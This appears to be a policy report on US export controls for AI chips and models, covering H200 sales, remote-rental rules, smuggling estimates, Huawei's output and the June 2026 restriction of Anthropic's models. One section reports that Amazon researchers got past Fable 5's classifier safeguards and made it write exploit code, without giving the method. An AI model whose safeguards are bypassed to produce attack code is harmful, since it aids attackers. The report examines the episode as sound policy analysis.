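A month later, just before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It would have largely exempted 18 allies and partners and set national caps for many other countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an allowance for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer each year, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies and allied governments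 protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration took 18 months to issue a replacement.

### Selling the H200 to China

The administration's largest relaxation came in January 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory can transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, is just under the TPP limit, while Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is well above it.

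Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and the exports must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. An American laboratory with no stake in the deal must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chip's specifications. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

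President Trump ordered a 25% tariff on these chips separately from the rule, the day before the rule took effect. The tariff is formally a tax on imports, but it applies to sales to China because Taiwanese-made chips must enter the United States for testing before being shipped there. The government probably used an import tax because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The volume condition still allows large exports. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could ask to send 300,000 to China. BIS reviews applications case by case and could still refuse. It expected only about 100 more applications a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the policy is hard to enforce and gives China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have.

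The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies, even though the chips would be further from the Chinese military. This restriction at least keeps the trade within a single channel, where the American government can count and test the chips.

### Renting chips abroad

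Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent remote access to them, using chips in someone else's data centre over the internet, so the chips never had to reach China. As BIS tightened the controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Buyers probably smuggled some of those chips into China, but they had less reason to while renting appeared to be legal. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

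On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on renting remote access to advanced AI chips. As an interim final rule, it took legal effect on 19 November, before the public comment period closes on 19 January 2027. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS rule. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

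The main provision is an end-use control, so whether a licence is required depends on how the chips will be used. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips that these customers use. BIS reviews applications case by case.

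With H100s, the limit works out at 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 758 chips. The National Law Review's lawyers made the same calculation for other hardware:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

These are small numbers for AI training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, a model it released in December 2024. On 758 chips of the same speed, the same training would take five months. The limit is also less than half the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders.

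The limit applies to use by the covered customers, regardless of the data centre's size. Under this provision, an operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 to Chinese companies without a licence, but not 800. If the operator had only 1,000 chips, renting out 700 could break BIS's 2023 controls, which the agency now interprets as forbidding unlicensed supply to a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power.

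Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work and data over a network as if they were one. But the provision does not seem to add up what a Chinese laboratory rents from unconnected operators. A laboratory might rent 700 H100s from each of ten large providers and stay below the limit at every one. Chips scattered this way would be poorly suited to training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but they could run thousands of small experiments. If small experiments are enough to speed up AI research, this is a serious gap.

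### Who has to check, and where licences are now necessary

The rule makes chip sellers responsible for knowing their customers' customers. Before shipping, a seller must obtain the data centre's records of its own customer checks, including whether anyone from a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from outside the covered countries that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

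These duties continue after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese ones, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. This applies even if the present operator played no part in importing the chips, and it also applies to data centres abroad that belong to American companies. The only exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, and do not generate new content. These arrangements must still be reported to BIS.

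The rule also requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. For other buyers, officials will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

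The rule also covers companies that design chips and have them made at a foreign factory. Factories must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and they now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is from China or another country of concern. The provision also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers cannot get the "authorized" status open to designers from many allied countries, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

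Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Shipments already in transit had a separate 30-day allowance. A Chinese laboratory can therefore keep using much of the computing power it rents for about three months, which is reasonable for ordinary commerce but very long if a lead were growing as fast as in the August 2027 scenario.

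### Whether BIS has authority over renting

The 2018 act covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items. Someone who rents computing time receives the results of calculations, not an item. For nearly twenty years, BIS advised companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

Congress has tried to give BIS clearer authority. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. On 12 January 2026 the House passed a new version that would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The bill has supporters in both parties but has not become law, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports resistance from industry and foreign governments.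 BIS had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the November rule.

BIS can point out that the rule formally regulates hardware, and that export law has long allowed the government to refuse a shipment because of what the recipient will do with it. The requirement for sellers to get a licence before sending chips to a data centre that serves Chinese customers therefore looks fairly secure. The requirement for a data centre that received its chips years ago is harder to defend, because the chips stay where they are. BIS can cite its own regulations, which define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use, but a court would have to decide whether Congress meant "transfer" to cover a new rental contract.

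The treatment of existing customers is harder to defend. WilmerHale point out that the rule does not specify which prohibition a data centre would break by continuing without a licence after 90 days. The rule also does not define the "significant" computing power that requires a licence, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million TPP limit. BIS asserts that its 2023 controls already covered data centres used mainly by Chinese companies and invites companies that broke them to report themselves, though many had relied on what BIS had told them about cloud computing.

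Courts might take a long time to settle these questions. The 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual procedures for challenging an agency's rules, so a company may have to wait until BIS tries to punish it and then argue that the rule is invalid. Foreign operators may comply anyway, because they need American chips for future data centres.

The lack of a remote access law matters more for chips inside the United States. The November rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in Virginia, because that chip has not been exported. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the Remote Access Security Act as a way to bring some foreign use of American data centres under export law. Without the act, a president who wanted to cut off such customers quickly would need the cloud companies' cooperation or another legal power.

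### Tightening the controls within weeks

The fastest step is to stop granting licences. BIS can refuse pending applications for H200s without changing the January rule, and it can suspend or revoke existing licences without notice. Either action takes effect the same day. But a refusal stops only sales that need a licence, and a revocation does not recover chips that have already arrived.

BIS can require a company to get a licence for a sale that would not otherwise need one by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, and BIS does not have to publish anything. BIS sent one to Nvidia in August 2022, six weeks before the first general controls. It sent another in April 2025 to stop unlicensed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. The November rule also lets BIS send these letters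 about data centres that present an unacceptable risk. A letter does not bind the recipient's competitors, so officials need to know every important supplier, and they usually follow the letter with a general rule.

General rules can also take effect quickly. The 2018 act lets BIS skip the notice and public comment that most agencies must provide, and the H200 rule took effect the day it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Most of the delay comes from drafting the text and getting other departments to agree. The H200 rule was six pages long, while the rule on renting was 132 pages and followed a year and a half of uncertainty. A contingency plan could save much of that time by including a drafted rule that lowers the 12 million TPP limit or restores the presumption of denial for H200s.

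At least one such text already exists. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on the list, to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. Two months later, its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended this rule until November 2026. BIS has since prolonged the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026), but could end it early with a short notice. It can also withdraw special export privileges from individual companies, as it did with three Chinese chipmakers on 23 November 2026.

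Restrictions on chipmaking tools take legal effect just as fast but reduce a rival's compute much later. The December 2024 rules cover foreign-made tools that contain any American chip, and BIS presumes that all foreign-made tools do. For most types of tool, the restriction applies only to factories with a special mark on the Entity List. BIS gave 16 companies that mark in 2024 and could add others by notice. It can also forbid Americans to service tools already in China. When it restricted such work at advanced factories in October 2022, American suppliers withdrew engineers within days. But a factory can keep running with the tools and spare parts it has, and a chip takes months to make. If the lead is growing by more than a year of ordinary progress each month, a ban on tools may reduce the rival's compute too late to affect the outcome.

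### Checking where chips are

All of these measures would work better if officials knew where exported chips had gone. Several proposals would have the chips help to prove it. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance *d* must satisfy

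d ≤ c · t / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and *t* is the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Slow networks make a chip seem further away than it is, never closer. The owner could cheat only by extracting the key and leaving another device near the server to answer in the chip's place. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, so officials would have to treat silence as a reason to investigate.

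The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks on exported advanced chips. BIS could act sooner by making the checks a condition of new licences, much as it already requires laboratory tests for H200s. Chips with a suitable key may need only new software, and Nvidia has developed optional software that can estimate where its chips are. Such software would not help locate chips already smuggled to China, because nobody there has a reason to install it.

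Location checks help against smuggling but do little about remote renting. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass every check while a laboratory in Beijing used it to train a model.

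## What chip controls do to the size of a lead

Chip controls stop new chips from reaching a rival, but the rival keeps the ones it already has. How much tighter controls add to a lead therefore depends on how large the rival's stock is compared with the new chips it would otherwise get each month, and on how much of that stock the leading country can still take away.

### An illustrative case

Suppose a rival has 100 units of compute and adds 6 a month, 4 from imports and 2 from its own factories. With no new controls, it has 136 units after six months. If the leading country cuts off all chip imports today, the rival has 112 instead, about 18% less. After one month, the difference is only about 4%.

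Now suppose 30 of the original 100 units are chips the rival rents abroad. Ending the rentals removes all 30 immediately, and the rival needs five months of normal supply to get back to 100.

The table applies these invented numbers to the August 2027 scenario in *AI 2027*, in which the rival makes 10 months of ordinary algorithmic progress each calendar month. The table assumes that if the rival has 20% less compute than it otherwise would, its progress is 20% slower. This probably overstates the effect, because a laboratory that is short of chips will drop its least promising experiments first.

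| Measure | Compute after six months | Shortfall | Algorithmic progress in those six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new controls | 136 | none | 60 months |
| End imports | 112 | 18% | 54 months |
| End rentals | 106 | 22% | 45 months |
| End both | 82 | 40% | 39 months |

Ending the rival's chip imports and ending its compute rentals leave it with similar amounts of compute after six months, but ending rentals reduces its progress by more than twice as much because the loss of compute starts on the first day. The leader, with a progress multiplier of 25, makes 150 months of progress in those six months. The gap grows by 90 months without new controls and by 111 with both measures, so most of the growth comes from the leader's own speed. A government that wants import controls to have much effect has to impose them well before the race speeds up.

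### How much compute China has

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many AI chips China has, and the government may not know either. Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated computing power. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and rented ones, and estimated the total at about 2.8 million, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and reached almost the same number. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods involve a lot of guesswork.

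In a later forecast, the Institute for Progress (IFP) expects China's compute to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That is roughly 5 or 6% of the present stock each month, close to the 6% in the example. About 65% of the compute would come from American-designed chips. Rented compute would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so ending rentals would remove over 40% of the expected growth as well as part of the existing stock.

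Ending licensed chip sales to China would achieve little at present. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that a "trivial" number of H200s had gone to China under licence. Refusing licences matters more for future sales. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

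### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first, on the export side, adds up the allegations in indictments and news investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected. The second, on the Chinese side, multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each handles.

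The export method gives a median estimate of about 530,000, and the resale method gives about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's compute at the time, but the 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute. The interval is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected.

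Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged export volume. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singapore firm Megaspeed reportedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. If undetected smuggling is just as concentrated, a few more prosecutions could reduce it considerably. But tighter rules make smuggling more profitable. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, after the US restricted the H20.

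### Rented chips

Tighter chip controls can work fastest on rented chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because they tend to be in larger clusters. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

ChinaTalk measures the effect of the November rental rule by how much later China reaches a given amount of compute than it would have without the rule. In the example, ending imports causes a four-month delay by the sixth month, because the rival would otherwise have had 112 units after two months. Every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would delay China by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, the six-month delay in the title would require stopping a little over half of the rentals.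 The delay in model quality would probably be shorter, because a follower can copy methods and learn from the leader's models.

Enforcement should be fairly easy if officials want it, because three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Pressure can also work without a formal decision. In early November, the cloud company Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials expressed concern.

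But the rule's exemption for recommendation systems could weaken it badly. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance could say it uses the chips to recommend videos, and BIS would have to check. Chinese companies can also rent through intermediaries, and ChinaTalk doubts the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly.

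Chinese laboratories seem to expect chip controls to cause serious delays. The Beijing company Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and capacity in China could not make up the shortfall, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. A rival, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but may now need until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

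These accounts come from anonymous sources. Z.AI was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). Moonshot is also unusually exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It has already stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the effect to vary because other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips.

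### What Chinese factories can replace

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips will be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and on paper each has about a seventh of the computing power.

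Epoch AI calculated Huawei's output from its supply of memory, the scarcest component. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower kind, and the rest use foreign memory that Chinese firms smuggled in or stockpiled before the controls of December 2024. The stockpile held more than 10 million memory stacks and should run out this year. So the memory controls have taken about two years to have their full effect, while Huawei's output rose.

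With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. China's total would be higher because it has other chipmakers. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Huawei accounted for about half of the sales of Chinese AI chips in China in 2025. Without smuggled memory, twice Huawei's output would still be less than a tenth of Nvidia's, and Google and Amazon add to the US total with their own AI chips.

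Satellite images give a similar picture. Epoch AI's analysts measured the cooling equipment at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, and used the amount of heat it can remove to estimate how much power the chips use. They compared this estimate with the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators, and estimated the number and type of chips from Huawei's sales. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, this is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest. Chips limit Horinger's capacity, since China has plenty of electricity.

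Horinger reached its present size in August 2026. The world's largest AI data centre had about the same capacity in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's records, so by this measure Huawei is two years behind. Horinger should grow by about 74%, to 141,000 H100-equivalents, by early 2028, while the capacity of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months.

A comparison of single sites is weak evidence about a whole country, though, and this one leaves out rented chips. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, data centres in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, more than eight times Horinger's capacity.

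### Running models on Huawei's chips

Peak computing power also underrates Huawei's chips for some kinds of work. A model generating text has to read its weights from memory repeatedly, so its speed depends more on memory bandwidth than on computing power. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 17% of the peak computing power of Nvidia's GB200 but half the memory bandwidth. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that after DeepSeek rewrote its software for the Huawei chip, the chip generated text about 30% as fast as a GB200. DeepSeek already uses Huawei chips to serve its V4.1 Flash model to large numbers of users, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*.

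This matters for automated AI research because the AI systems doing the research spend much of their time generating text and code. A country that lost its rented Nvidia chips could keep many of these systems running on domestic chips. It would have more trouble with experiments that involve training new models, because training depends most on arithmetic speed.

Huawei's chips have a mixed but improving record in training AI models. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In April 2026, Huawei said that DeepSeek had used its chips for part of V4's training, as The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports. DeepSeek now plans to do the initial training of its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут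 обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026).

Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it has already trained a large model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The newsletter China AI Dispatch points out that the training wasn't necessarily cheap or efficient, and that a company might train this way only because it couldn't buy H100s. Still, export controls were supposed to prevent training on this scale.

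### Sixteen times the compute, half a year ahead

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A large advantage in compute does not produce a proportionate lead. Chinese laboratories are good at getting more out of each chip, and they can learn from American models by distillation. American companies also have far more paying customers, and serving them uses up chips.

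China's progress so far has depended heavily on chips that the controls did not stop. Transformer judges that Moonshot almost certainly trained Kimi K3, its July 2026 flagship, on American chips. China's present lag arose under controls with large gaps, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if the United States closed those gaps. It does suggest that even a big reduction in China's compute would lengthen the American lead by only months, unless the United States also stopped Chinese laboratories from learning from American models.

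### Whether controls help China in the long run

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter controls because Chinese laboratories have the talent to compete but are held back by a lack of compute. Because experiments need chips, an advantage in compute also becomes an advantage in algorithms, and automated AI research would strengthen this effect. Anthropic thinks closing the gaps in the controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

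The figures on Chinese production support the claim about compute, but Anthropic's 12 to 24 months looks optimistic. In ChinaTalk's model, the rental rule delays China's compute by about six months by the end of 2028, and its AI models by less. Measures against distillation and smuggling would have to add a large further delay to reach 12 to 24 months.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known opponent of the controls, arguing that they drive Chinese developers to Huawei and deprive American companies of a market. In April he said that if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". DeepSeek released V4, adapted for Huawei's chips, the same month. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba then hurried to order Huawei chips, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026). Nvidia had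 at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies had 41% in 2025.

Epoch AI explains how a switch to Huawei's chips could speed up Huawei's progress. Laboratories that train large models on the chips find faults in the software and tell Huawei what future models will need. Huawei then improves its products, which attracts more laboratories. Nvidia built much of its software advantage this way. The process has barely started for Huawei, as its software is still years behind and Chinese laboratories prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them.

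IFP replies that American chips would add to China's compute without replacing domestic ones, because Beijing can preserve demand for Chinese chips through purchasing rules. Huawei's memory shortage supports this argument, since a company that cannot make enough chips loses few sales to a competitor. Beijing's behaviour supports it too. Beijing blocked imports of the H20 in 2025, and Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that by late April 2026 China had bought none of the more powerful chips Washington had decided to allow. Nvidia therefore could not count on recovering the market even if Washington lifted the controls.

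China announced in 2014, long before the AI chip controls, that it wanted to lead in every major part of the chip industry by 2030, so it is hard to say whether the controls caused its drive for self-sufficiency. Kyle Chan thinks American restrictions greatly accelerated that drive. He also thinks they slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. If he is right, lifting the controls now would not undo the effect, because China has learned that the United States can cut off its supply of chips.

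Opponents also argue that chip controls push Chinese laboratories to work more efficiently. These laboratories have developed models that use only part of their network for each word, and ways of calculating with shorter numbers. Kyle Chan attributes their focus on such methods largely to the shortage of chips. But Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, so American companies, which have far more chips, can use them too.

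Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit if they had fewer chips, while Nvidia would earn billions from selling to them, so both companies' forecasts deserve less weight than the production figures. Those figures fit parts of both arguments.

The strength of each argument depends on when automated AI research becomes fast. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If that acceleration comes in 2027 or 2028, China will still depend on foreign chips, and greater self-sufficiency in the 2030s will come too late to help it keep up. If it comes in 2035, the United States may by then have lost its market in China, and with it the ability to cut off China's supply. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan told VOA that he expects the gap between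 American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, while China's AI industry may become less vulnerable to restrictions over time.

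## Controls on access to the models themselves

A rival short of chips can still benefit from the leader's chips by using the leader's models. Anyone with an account can send requests to a model running in an American data centre and get text or code back. The user receives neither chips nor model weights, so chip controls do not apply.

Foreign hackers or armed forces could break into networks with a model that finds software flaws. A rival laboratory could copy some of the model's ability by distillation. If models also automate AI research, a rival that can rent the leader's best model gets part of the leader's speed-up. For example, if a Chinese laboratory's research went twice as fast with its own models and five times as fast with American ones, American companies would be helping it catch up by selling it access.

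### Weights, outputs and access

A government can control a model's weights, some of its outputs, or all use of it. Export law fits weights best, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, because a company can send them abroad. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect a laboratory's foreign employees. A control on outputs would block foreign users from receiving certain answers, such as working attack code, and would depend on filters to recognise them. A control on access would keep foreigners from using the model at all, including for harmless tasks such as drafting an email.

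The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 barred companies from sending the weights of models above a certain training compute to China and other countries in the most restricted group. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in close allied countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Open-weight models were exempt. The Commerce Department never enforced this control and later rescinded it, so it had no general rule on models to apply when it decided in June 2026 that a model was dangerous.

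### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave only selected organisations access to Mythos 5, for defensive work. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, the most important of which were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking.

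Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of their report.

Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. A source close to the company told Fox Business that they asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS had used the same kind of letter against Nvidia's chip sales. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person'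 wherever located", and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply (Bloomberg's account of the text, reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, since an internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship. Within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

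Lutnick may have intended this. According to a reporter's post on Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban meant the company could not offer the model at all, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the report is accurate, the department used export law to pull a product from the domestic market.

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the model's licence requirement. Vetting a short list of organisations is much easier than vetting the public. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

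He based the withdrawal on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to new models, along with staff and compute. The government obtained these commitments about future models in 18 days, though no statute required them. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless programming work.

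### Disputed reasons

Lutnick did not explain the specific danger in his letter. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, gave the fullest defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused when the government asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had destroyed trust, and other sources said the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of its new AI policy.

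Anthropic says the jailbreak gave users nothing new. Its researchers gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic also says that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic, which is under investigation, reported both findings. Administration officials believed the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full hacking ability, but they have published no test showing this.

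The government's internal process was also limited. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place (S&P Global, 2026). He said an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he pointed to CAISI.

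Some observers thought the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly planned nothing similar for other models with comparable hacking skills. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, could not tell whether the order reflected a legal campaign against one company or extreme caution about security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's marketing, arguing that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government may believe it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) includes both reactions.

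Two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to hold back a new model, so revenge alone does not explain its actions. OpenAI got a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic got an order with penalties three days after its own. The evidence fits a government that was worried about all models of this kind and quicker to coerce a company it distrusted.

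### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the 2018 export control act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation that allows an is-informed letter when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

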